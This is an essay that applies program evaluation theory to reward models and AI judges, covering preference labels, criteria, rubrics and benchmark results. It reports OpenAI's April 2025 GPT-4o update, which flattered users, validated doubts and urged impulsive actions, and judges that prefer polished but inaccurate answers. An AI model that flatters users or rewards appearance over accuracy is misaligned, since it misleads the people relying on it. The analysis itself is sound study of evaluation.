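# What professional evaluation theory implies for reward models and AI judges

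## Background: how AI outputs are scored and how professional evaluators reach a verdict

Reward models and AI judges are AI systems that score the outputs of other AI systems. A reward model reads an answer and returns a number. An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions and can return a number, a choice between two answers, or a paragraph of criticism. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train their models, to choose which draft answer to show a user, and to decide whether a new model is better than an old one. In each case, they treat the score as a verdict on which output is good.

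Program evaluation is older than AI scoring and mostly unconnected to it. Its practitioners judge the quality of clinics, school curricula and public policies, and they have debated for decades what justifies such judgements. The dominant view is that a verdict needs explicit criteria, a standard of performance on each, evidence, and a rule for combining the results. AI scores often come with few of these. Evaluators disagree about whether that is a defect or simply how good judgement works.

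### Reward models

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as arithmetic. There is no answer key for a request like "explain this clause in plain English", so developers rely on human choices. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other attributes the colour to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first answer, and the pair becomes one item of training data, with the first labelled "chosen" and the second "rejected".

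Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small final layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single number, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They run the prompt through it with the chosen answer and again with the rejected answer, then adjust the model so that the chosen answer gets the higher number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the gap between the two numbers into a probability that an annotator would prefer one answer to the other. Although it is trained on pairs, the finished reward model takes one prompt and one answer and outputs one number. Variants for mathematics and similar work include outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

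*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, describes a reward model's score as proportional to "(some aspects of)" the quality of the text, and the qualifier is important. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what goes into this single number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface on the annotator's screen.

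The process does have criteria. Annotators usually work from detailed instructions, and Lambert points to the ones OpenAI released for its InstructGPT model in 2022, which include pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. But outsiders seldom see such documents, and the final score doesn't show which instructions an answer met and which it broke.

### AI judges

An AI judge doesn't need training on pairs, although developers sometimes provide it. Researchers call the use of AI judges "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a language model generating an evaluation from the material being judged and a context that contains the instructions and anything else the judge may need. The evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a choice from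 a longer list.

The judge's instructions matter a great deal. In MT-Bench, a well-known early test of chatbots, the judge receives a user's question and two answers. The prompt, which Lambert reprints in full, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as examples of factors to consider. It also includes a warning against favouring an answer for its length, its position on the page or the name of the assistant that wrote it. The judge then writes a short explanation and finishes with A, B or a tie. The prompt sets no minimum standard of accuracy and gives no rule for choosing when the more detailed answer is also the less accurate one.

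Some prompts have the judge score several dimensions separately. Gu and colleagues reproduce a template in which the judge rates a news summary from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions. They also describe a method called Language-Model-as-an-Examiner, in which the judge marks accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness from 1 to 3 and then gives an overall mark from 1 to 5 in light of those four. They report no formula for deriving the overall mark from the other four, which leaves that step to the judge.

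An ordinary AI judge also works only from the material it is given. If it receives only a summary of a contract, it can assess the prose but cannot verify the facts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collects work on judges that gather missing evidence before they decide, for instance by running code or retrieving a document.

Reward models and AI judges overlap in practice. Many developers now have an AI judge, rather than a person, choose between the two answers in a training pair, and some use a judge's verdict directly as the reward.

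### What developers do with the scores

Reward models were first used for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model under training (the "policy") writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Human annotators take no part in this stage, so their past choices affect the policy only through the reward model.

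A second use of reward models is to select among a policy's answers without changing the policy. The standard method is *best-of-N sampling*, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as drawing N answers to the same prompt, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected score, with diminishing returns, but requires generating more text. Whether the answers also improve depends on how trustworthy the reward model is. Developers filter training data in a similar way, keeping the examples that score well and discarding the rest.

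People also use scores to compare whole models. Two models answer the same set of prompts, an AI judge picks a winner on each, and the tally goes into a leaderboard or a launch announcement. The thing being evaluated is now the model rather than a single answer, although each verdict is still about individual answers. Professional evaluators call whatever is being evaluated the *evaluand*. The term is starting to appear in AI research, where You et al. use it for the responses and transcripts that AI judges read.

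### Program evaluation and its definition of evaluation

Evaluation became a profession in the later twentieth century. In the United States, two older societies merged in 1986 to form the American Evaluation Association, and in 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a framework for evaluating health programs, which it updated in 2024. Michael Scriven, the philosopher who did most to work out the field's logic, counted more than twenty branches in *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (1999), including the evaluation of products, personnel, proposals and policies. Program evaluation had the largest job market at the time. Clients who hire a program evaluator, he wrote, want to know not only what happened and why, but also whether the program was worth its cost, whether it did unintended harm, whether its methods were ethical, and whether there is a better way to do the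 same thing.

Scriven defined evaluation as the determination of merit, worth or significance, and the American Evaluation Association's statement closely follows his definition. BetterEvaluation's *What is evaluation? (AEA statement)* argues from the association's wording that, because evaluation must be systematic, a judgement that makes no reference to credible evidence or transparent values does not qualify. On that reading, a reward model's score alone is not an evaluation, even if it is accurate and often agrees with people.

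*Merit* is how good something is as an example of its kind. A faithful, well-organised summary of a contract has merit no matter who reads it.

*Worth* is the value of a thing to particular people in particular circumstances. The same summary is worth little to a reader who gets it too late to use it or cannot read its language.

### The four steps

In *Reasoning in evaluation* (1995), Deborah Fournier distinguished the general logic that all approaches to evaluation share from the "working logic" by which each approach fills in the details. She had developed the idea in her dissertation, *Reasoning in Evaluation* (1993). The general logic has four steps, and breakfast cereal, an example from Owen in *Evaluation fundamentals*, illustrates them.

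The evaluator first establishes criteria, which are the respects in which the evaluand can be better or worse. Owen's criteria for cereal are fibre, fat, sugar and sodium. They reflect a view of what cereal is for and don't come from the data, so someone who cared mainly about taste or price would have chosen others.

Evaluators next set standards, which define the level of performance on each criterion that counts as good, acceptable or poor. If sugar is a criterion for judging cereals, a standard would be the number of grams per serving above which a cereal counts as poor.

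Then the evaluator measures how the thing being evaluated performs and compares the result with the standards. For cereal, measuring means reading the label or sending a sample to a laboratory.

The last step is synthesis, which Scriven defined as combining ratings on several dimensions into one overall rating. A cereal may be high in fibre but also very salty, and those two facts alone don't determine whether it is a good cereal. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining them, such as a weighted total or a limit on salt that no amount of fibre can offset.

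Scriven explains that synthesis is hard because it combines factual premises, such as a cereal's sugar content, with value premises, such as the claim that less sugar is better. Further measurement of cereals can't establish a value premise, which has to come from a source such as an assessment of people's needs, the law, professional standards or ethics. *The overall evaluative conclusion as an element of evaluation practice* (MacDonald, 2019) compares Fournier's four steps with a six-step version by the evaluator Jane Davidson. Davidson adds a decision on how important each criterion is, and a separate conclusion on each criterion before the overall one. These small additions make it harder to hide value premises in the overall conclusion.

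People obviously reach sensible verdicts without doing any of this. The evaluator Julian King, in *Criteria and standards*, imagines a man called Morris who spends $100 on shoes because they fit, the brand is good, he can afford them and he just likes them. King's view is that criteria and standards are at work even there, in the background, and that Morris has no need to spell them out because nobody else has a stake in his shoes. A program that affects other people's lives is different. If the evaluator writes down the criteria and standards, a critic can point to the exact one she rejects, and if the evaluator writes them down in advance, nobody can move the goalposts once the evidence is in. (Not everyone accepts that gut judgement has criteria hidden inside it. Robert Stake and his students defend a holistic approach, in which an evaluator perceives quality from the first contact with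 a program.)

Professional evaluators don't reliably follow the methods that textbooks teach. MacDonald describes a study of 40 Canadian evaluation reports in which only half made any judgement beyond presenting evidence, and none explained how the evaluators had combined their information to reach one. In a New Zealand study of 30 reports, 24 contained evaluative conclusions, but only 13 of those based them on criteria or other comparators defined in the report. Requiring an AI judge to follow the four steps therefore holds it to a professional ideal that many human evaluators don't meet.

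### Two meanings of "rubric"

The word "rubric" causes confusion between the two fields. In evaluation, a rubric describes what each grade looks like. In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven uses the word for a set of standards that covers all the grades, and King's rubrics are tables with criteria down one side and levels of performance along the other. Under an evaluator's rubric for accuracy, a contract summary might be "excellent" only if every date and amount matches the contract, and "poor" if it contains any error a reader could act on.

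In AI training, "rubric" usually means a weighted checklist. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, open with a definition any evaluator would recognise, since it mentions different levels of performance. Their formal definition is looser. It requires only a set of criteria for one prompt, with optional descriptions of levels, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Such a rubric might contain "gives the notice period correctly" and "mentions the deposit", each with a weight. It supplies criteria and a rule for combining the scores, but it may set no standards beyond whether each criterion is met. So a developer who reports training "with rubrics" may have done less than an evaluator would assume, or something different.

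### A tenant's lease

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The chatbot drafts two. Answer A is polished, with clear headings, and covers everything: rent, deposit, repairs, renewal and notice. But it gives the notice period as one month, and the lease requires two. Answer B is a few short paragraphs with no headings, and everything in it is correct.

A holistic judge reaches an overall verdict without giving separate scores on stated criteria or using a stated rule to combine them. Such a judge reads both and prefers A.

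This result is plausible, and the MT-Bench instructions would allow it. A has more depth and detail, B is more accurate, and the prompt lets the judge decide which matters more. A professional evaluator would first define what makes a summary of a lease good. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for how researchers should document their use of AI judges, uses summarisation to show why this matters, because different definitions of the criteria capture different ideas of a good summary. The evaluator would then have to decide whether one wrong term is tolerable, check the sentence about notice against the clause in the lease, and decide how far good presentation can make up for inaccuracy.

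The judge's preference takes effect without any of that. If the chatbot uses it to select an answer, the tenant gets A, gives one month's notice and may owe a second month's rent. If it is used to compare two models, the model that wrote A gets the point. If it is used in training, the policy becomes slightly more likely to write an answer like A for the next tenant who asks.

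## What a preference can and cannot support

Suppose a reward model scores Answer A, the polished lease summary with the wrong notice period, above Answer B. A developer could take that to mean that annotators would choose A, or that A is the better summary. The first claim is a prediction, which the developer can check by showing annotators the pair. The second is an evaluation, and it could be false even if every annotator chose A.

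### From a prediction to a verdict

An argument for either claim needs data, a conclusion, and a *warrant*, the principle that justifies drawing the conclusion from the data. For the prediction, the data are the past choices used to train the reward model, and the warrant is that the model's predictions are also accurate on new pairs. Developers can test the warrant directly by holding back some labelled pairs and counting how often the model picks the same answer as the annotator.

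An argument that "A is the better summary" can use the prediction that annotators would choose A as data, but it needs a new warrant, such as "the summary that annotators would choose is the better one". Held-out pairs can't test this warrant. If a reward model matched the annotators on every pair, the prediction would be more secure, but the evaluation would have no more support than before. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for a related reason. Developers train reward models to match choices, but they care about the quality of the final policy.

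Developers seldom state the second claim, but they rely on it whenever they train a policy to produce higher-scoring answers, the procedure that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. If the scores only predict which answers annotators will click, this training makes little sense unless the clicked answers are usually better. Best-of-N sampling depends on the same assumption.

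In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might play, each of which would justify relying on their preferences for a different reason. Under "extension", annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every pair of responses, so a label is right if the designers would have given it. Under "evidence", annotators provide information about something else, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Under "authority", annotators have the right to decide, as a "mini-legislature" whose choices bind the developer even when the developer disagrees.

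Each of these roles has different requirements. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers can check labels against their own judgement and overrule the ones they dislike, but then "A is better" means only that the designers would think so. If annotators are to provide evidence about the notice period, they have to read the lease and be able to understand it. Authority requires a representative group and a developer who has agreed to defer to it, so hiring a lone annotator doesn't confer it. High agreement among annotators is reassuring if they are judging a matter of fact, but largely irrelevant if they are voting.

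Coyne finds that developers often leave the annotators' role unstated. He recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the lease, a representative panel might decide what tone people like, while someone competent to read the contract checks the notice period.

### Scriven on values and preferences

Developers turn to preferences when, as Lambert puts it, there is no right answer. Many social scientists once held a more general version of this view, called the value-free doctrine. They believed that science can establish facts but cannot support evaluative conclusions, because purely factual premises cannot entail a value. Scriven blames this doctrine for keeping the social sciences away from most questions of social concern for most of the twentieth century.

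Scriven makes two arguments against the doctrine. The first borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle: if Jones promised to repay Smith, it follows that Jones should repay him, because promises by definition create obligations. Philosophers still dispute this example, since the word "promise" may already carry the obligation, but Scriven's second argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that scientists constantly evaluate instruments, data, experimental designs and each other's papers, and that the difference between astronomy and astrology is essentially the quality of the data and the inferences. In *Evaluation: Future Tense*, Scriven (2001) notes that even the American Psychological Association, whose discipline was a leading proponent of the doctrine, lists seven criteria of merit for manuscripts in its publication manual.

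So anyone who accepts those judgements as rational can't also dismiss all evaluation as an expression of preference. That includes a machine-learning researcher who reports that one reward model is better than another and expects colleagues to agree on the basis of reasons. The argument doesn't show that *every* evaluation can be justified. Scriven thinks claims in wine tasting and in criticism of contemporary painting can't be substantiated at all, and judging many chatbot responses, such as a short poem, may be closer to judging wine or contemporary painting than to choosing a laboratory instrument.

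For Scriven, one of the doctrine's mistakes was to treat personal taste as the model for all value claims. He lists several other types:

- *Market value* is the price a thing should fetch under fair conditions of sale.
- *Real value* is what a careful evaluation finds after applying properly established criteria of merit. An adviser can accept the market value of a house and still call it overpriced.
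- *Public values* include legal, ethical, scientific and professional values, to which an evaluator can appeal when the verdict has to be acceptable to other people.
- *Standards* set specific levels of public values, such as the maximum distance between a machine operator and a fire extinguisher.

He adds two minor types to avoid confusion. The first is a factual statement that is evaluative in context, such as that a sprinter broke a world record. The second is praise that only means something is a good example of its kind, as in "the perfect storm". Each type needs different evidence and supports different conclusions.

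On this account, preferences are real and testable. If a woman says she prefers classic literature to contemporary fiction, a visitor can check her shelves. But a preference supports evaluative conclusions only within "exactly the same circle of applicability", meaning for the people who hold it. A car adviser needs to know what the client likes, and knowing what forty other drivers like is of limited help. Likewise, if forty annotators like detailed summaries with headings, then to that extent such a summary is good for them. The tenant isn't one of the forty, so to reach a conclusion about him, the developer has to add a premise, perhaps that he shares their tastes, or that they were judging on his behalf and knew how to.

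Even the tenant's own preference wouldn't settle the matter, because Scriven separates what people want from what they need. He ranks wants as the least important kind of value for professional evaluation, and says everyone knows that the test of a product is whether it meets its users' needs. The tenant wants a summary he can read in a minute, but he also needs the right notice period, whether or not he thinks to ask about it. If the chatbot asks him to rate A right after he reads it, he will probably rate it highly, because he won't learn of the mistake until the landlord asks for another month's rent.

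Scriven makes the point about needs while criticising the substitute social scientists adopted when evaluation was off limits. They turned a program's goals into measurable objectives and called the program a success if it met them. But a program can meet goals that were set too low or had nothing to do with the people it served. Agreement with annotators is a similar substitute. It gives developers something to measure and lets them put off deciding what a good answer is.

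### What annotators reward

This would matter little if annotators reliably chose the better answer. In an early test of whether they do, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Another was "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting material the user supplied, as Answer A does with the notice period. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models of the time and the rest by people.

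The researchers then fitted a regression to see how much each error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten error types had an effect. Refusal had the largest, and factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four with no effect were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of outputs, so the result doesn't show that annotators are indifferent to errors such as harmful content.

A second experiment used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may simply deserve more confidence, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't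 determine the causal direction. The comparison with their own checks is better evidence of a bias, although it relies on them as the experts.

The models in that study are long obsolete, and the weights it found come from three tasks and one pool of crowdworkers. Its authors also expected trained, well-paid annotators to do better. A more recent paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a label records a preference at all. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In two sets of human feedback, removing annotators whose ratings were highly inconsistent reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts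 and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Reversing a verdict doesn't make the new one right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences between a clearly better and a clearly worse response, but they worry about contested questions such as harm or political neutrality. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that labels are more like survey answers than observations of a fixed preference, so the wording and layout of the question help determine the result. Scriven's bookshelf test relies on a pattern in someone's behaviour, and one click on one pair is much weaker evidence, even of what the annotator likes.

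### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This is an unusually well-documented case of a developer concluding that a model was better because users liked it, and then having to retract that conclusion.

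The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report a test that isolated the thumbs signal, and it described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data "risky".

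Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to act on the users' approval rather than the testers' unease. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28.

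The company did have a relevant criterion. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But it had no pre-launch test for it, so the decision rested on plenty of evidence about approval and almost none about flattery. The users' approval was a fact, and it supported a conclusion about what those users liked during the trial. It didn't show that the model was good for them, or for anyone who came to ChatGPT with a delusion or a grievance. (The one warning that turned out to be right came from people who hadn't put a name to the problem, which is awkward for anyone who thinks evaluation needs explicit criteria from the start.)

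OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure of what users want, but it would still measure only what they want. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and a review in which problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, however good the user metrics were.

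### Replies in defence of preference scores

A reward model is only an instrument, as a developer might point out. Its score is not a claim that one summary is better, just as a thermometer reading is not a claim that a room is too hot. But someone has to make that claim before acting on it, and the developer who returns summary A to the tenant has acted on it.

A stronger version of this reply is that no individual score needs defending as long as training on the scores produces a good policy, which the developer can establish separately. Scriven unintentionally supports this when he remarks that doctors evaluated aspirin for fifty years without knowing how it worked. By the same reasoning, a developer could justify an opaque reward model by its results. This seems right for training, provided that the later tests do more than count preferences again, which is all OpenAI's user trial did.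 The argument is weaker for best-of-N sampling, where the score determines which answer the user sees and the user may be the first person to check it.

Others will say that the labels already contain the criteria, because an annotator who picks an answer is reporting which one better meets the written guidelines, whatever her personal tastes. The best statement of this view comes from critics of preferences, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024). In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they reject what they call the preferentist approach, on which human values amount to preferences and AI systems should satisfy them. They object that preferences change, and that people construct them from reasons and values that matter more. Yet they also think that training on human feedback mostly doesn't follow this approach, despite how its practitioners describe it. Annotators typically answer questions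 like "how well do these responses follow the instructions?", and their answers are judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". Their preferences derive from a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and a machine can learn an approximation of that standard from them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same reading.

If they are right, and for labels made under guidelines they probably are, then a reward model predicts more than likes and dislikes. The missing warrant is then that annotators applied the right standard and applied it competently, which still needs support. Hosking and colleagues gave their annotators an explicit definition of factual error and told them to judge it in absolute terms, but the annotators still marked answers as less factual when the only thing wrong was that the answers responded to a different prompt. A bad overall impression seems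 to have affected a judgement that should have been separate. Guidelines can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own reading consistently.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, as Lambert says, the links between a developer's specification, its data and its model's behaviour are largely unaudited. The reply also doesn't apply to thumbs-up data, since ordinary users have no guidelines.

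Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward number is reasonable in narrow settings where people readily trade one value against another, such as correctness against verbosity in a maths solution. A reward model that learned those trade-offs is unlikely to be a good guide elsewhere. For example, a tenant about to give notice may not accept the same trade-off between accuracy and polish as someone reading a news summary.

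The strongest moral objection to criteria is that they are less democratic than preferences, because evaluators who decide what a good answer is impose their values on everyone else, whereas preference data let people speak for themselves. Professional evaluators take this worry seriously. King holds that things have only the value people place on them, and that an evaluator's own values aren't the ones that count. He recommends working out the criteria and standards with the people a program affects.

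Collecting preferences doesn't avoid value judgements either, because the developer still chooses whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine answers when people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. That is a fine measure of what the users would enjoy, but using it to decide what the model should do leaves out the copyright holders, who the paper suggests might deserve a veto. Someone who goes with the majority anyway has made a judgement about whose interests matter.

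They propose instead that an AI system be aligned with standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. This is close to King's recommendation, though they reach it from philosophy and economics. It is also much harder than counting clicks. They say they can't give a definitive account of a good assistant, and they leave open most of the practical question of who negotiates and what happens when the parties don't agree. Until someone settles that, a developer can easily present its own decisions about what users need as what they actually need.

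### Earlier links between the two fields

Nobody seems to have applied program evaluation theory directly to reward models or AI judges. The closest work on AI uses a related theory, measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure abstract concepts such as democracy and to check that the measures are valid. *LLJ Cards* bases its guidance on this theory, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the same tradition.

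Evaluators have mostly written about whole AI systems and their effects on people. *Beyond technical adequacy* (2025), an article in the journal *Evaluation*, proposes a framework for the social and organisational effects that technical measures miss. *Four principles for evaluating AI*, by Axelrod, Stern and colleagues on the American Evaluation Association's blog, makes a similar case for studying effects on communities. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) criticise forced choices between two answers for covering only "a narrow band of possible behaviors", but they propose large trials of AI systems in use rather than better support for a verdict on a single answer. *Artificial intelligence and validity* (2023) is about where AI can help evaluators defend their own findings.

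J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* probably comes closest in practice. J-PAL is a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programs, and its framework includes scoring a model's answers on criteria such as relevance, empathy and completeness. This covers the first of Fournier's four steps and part of the third.

A developer can use measurement theory to find out whether an AI judge's accuracy scores track accuracy, but not how much accuracy a lease summary needs.

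## Criteria: where they come from and what justifies them

A developer who decides to score lease summaries on explicit criteria still has to choose the criteria. Accuracy seems an obvious choice and clear headings seem more doubtful, but a critic could reasonably ask for a justification of either. Professional evaluators have several established ways to provide one. AI developers need criteria for thousands of unrelated prompts, so they mostly use faster methods and often have less justification for the criteria they end up with.

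### How evaluators derive criteria

Evaluators usually start with what a thing is for. Scriven argues that people learn what makes a good apple, such as having no worms or bruises, separately from what makes a good clinic, rather than learning a general property called "good" and looking for it in both. Judging a clinic takes specialist knowledge that keeps changing, because the equipment a clinic needs depends on the state of medicine. A lease summary, for example, is meant to tell a tenant what he has agreed to without making him read the whole contract, so it should state the terms correctly, include the ones he has to act on, and use words he understands.

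Clear headings have a weaker claim to being a criterion. Scriven's *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (2000) separates criteria from *indicators*. A criterion is part of what an expert means by a good thing of that kind, while an indicator only tends to accompany merit. For a wristwatch, keeping accurate time is a criterion. The name Rolex on the dial is an indicator, and in Scriven's opinion a poor one. Indicators are often easier to check, but people quickly learn to fake them. Headings help a tenant find the clause about repairs, but they are mostly an indicator, because careful writers tend to use them, though careless writers can too.

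Scriven tests a list of criteria by imagining something that satisfies every item and still isn't good. His first list for watches covers accuracy, a readable dial, durability, comfort and an adjustable band. A watch could meet all five criteria and still be nearly impossible to reset without the manual, which is a serious flaw for anyone who flies between time zones. He therefore adds ease of setting to the list.

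A needs assessment identifies the people a thing affects and what they need. Thinking only about what the thing is for may miss some of those people. Davidson's recommended tools include this assessment and a simple model of how the evaluand is supposed to meet those needs, according to Mavrot, Potluka and colleagues in *What evaluation criteria are used in policy evaluation research*. The tenant needs to move out without paying for a month he doesn't live there, which is a reason to put the notice period on the list of criteria.

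Other criteria come from laws and professional standards. If the law overrides a clause in the lease, a lawyer would expect the summary to mention this, even though the tenant didn't ask. Some fields have standard lists. Evaluators of development aid, for example, use the OECD's six criteria: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. Mavrot and colleagues report complaints that such lists ignore the details of a particular program and the people it affects.

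Evaluators can also consult staff and participants about criteria, as Stake recommends, though he concedes that the evaluator sometimes knows the relevant criteria better than anyone. Abma, another evaluator, warns that choosing some criteria means excluding others, along with the people who hold them. Practice is less consistent than this theory. Mavrot and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the 34 articles they reviewed on evaluation in social services never defined the term "evaluation criteria".

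### Goals and unlisted effects

Scriven rejects judging a program by whether it achieved what its makers wanted. Their goals may have been too low or immoral, or may have ignored people's needs, and goals leave out side effects. A program can also reach its goals at far too high a cost, or miss them and still be excellent because they were too ambitious. In his view, goals are for planning and managing, and evaluators came to rely on them because the managers who paid for early program evaluations wanted to know whether they had met their goals.

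Scriven proposed *goal-free evaluation* in 1972 as an alternative. The evaluator avoids learning the program's official goals, looks for its actual effects, intended or not, and judges them against the needs of the people affected. Suppose a developer wants lease summaries that tenants can read in under a minute. An evaluator who knows this will probably time readers. One who doesn't might interview tenants after they move out and find that several who relied on the summaries paid an extra month's rent.

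This method is too slow for scoring individual answers and is better suited to evaluating whole models. It would have been useful before the GPT-4o update, when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It still requires criteria, because an evaluator who finds an unexpected effect has to say why it is good or bad.

### Experts as a source of criteria

AI developers come closest to an evaluator's method when they have people with relevant expertise write the criteria. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months.

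In HealthBench, a physician's judgement about what a good reply to a conversation would contain becomes a list of specific requirements, each with a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI answers to medical searches. About 70% of the criteria it applied described content that an answer should include, and the rest described content to avoid.

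The physicians' competence is the justification for these criteria. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one element above another and no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. This is a fair complaint about the documentation, but it doesn't show that the criteria are wrong. A physician may have an excellent reason for requiring a warning about a drug interaction and not write it down. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, so a critic can trace each one to its source. However, guidelines may not cover everything a good reply needs, such as tact with a frightened patient.

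### Asking a model for criteria

Few developers can hire 262 physicians. The cheapest alternative is to give a language model the prompt and ask it to list what a good answer would contain. Only the model's general knowledge of good answers justifies the resulting checklist. *RubricHub* (2026) warns that criteria written from the prompt alone are often generic, invented or irrelevant to the answers models actually give.

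Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much worse such criteria are than human ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each with a recorded human preference. For every prompt, two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. AI judges then chose one answer from each pair using no criteria, criteria they had written themselves, or the human criteria. The percentages show how often each judge agreed with the recorded preference.

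| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges were more accurate with human criteria than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Writing more lists of criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four lists per prompt to 46.8% with 32. The gap was widest on safety prompts, where judges chose correctly 25% to 39% of the time with model-written criteria and at least 89% of the time with human criteria. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models not listing refusal as a requirement.

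In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to notice the gap and ask. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so they favour an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure. (Some users would rather have a rough estimate with the assumption stated, so the human criteria involve a value judgement too.)

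The absolute percentages are low partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs likely to mislead a judge, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The judges they tested are also no longer the strongest models available. A judgment counts as "correct" if it agrees with a recorded preference. But the annotators couldn't tailor their criteria to answers they hadn't seen, so the match between their criteria and other people's choices is not merely circular.

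Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small models write lists of criteria for pairs of answers in which the worse answer was more polished. Most lists barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. They then generated five lists per pair, had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5, and kept 300 pairs that had at least one good list and one poor one. A judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no criteria, 74.7% with good lists, and 49.3% with poor ones. For the other judge, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5%, and 39.6%.

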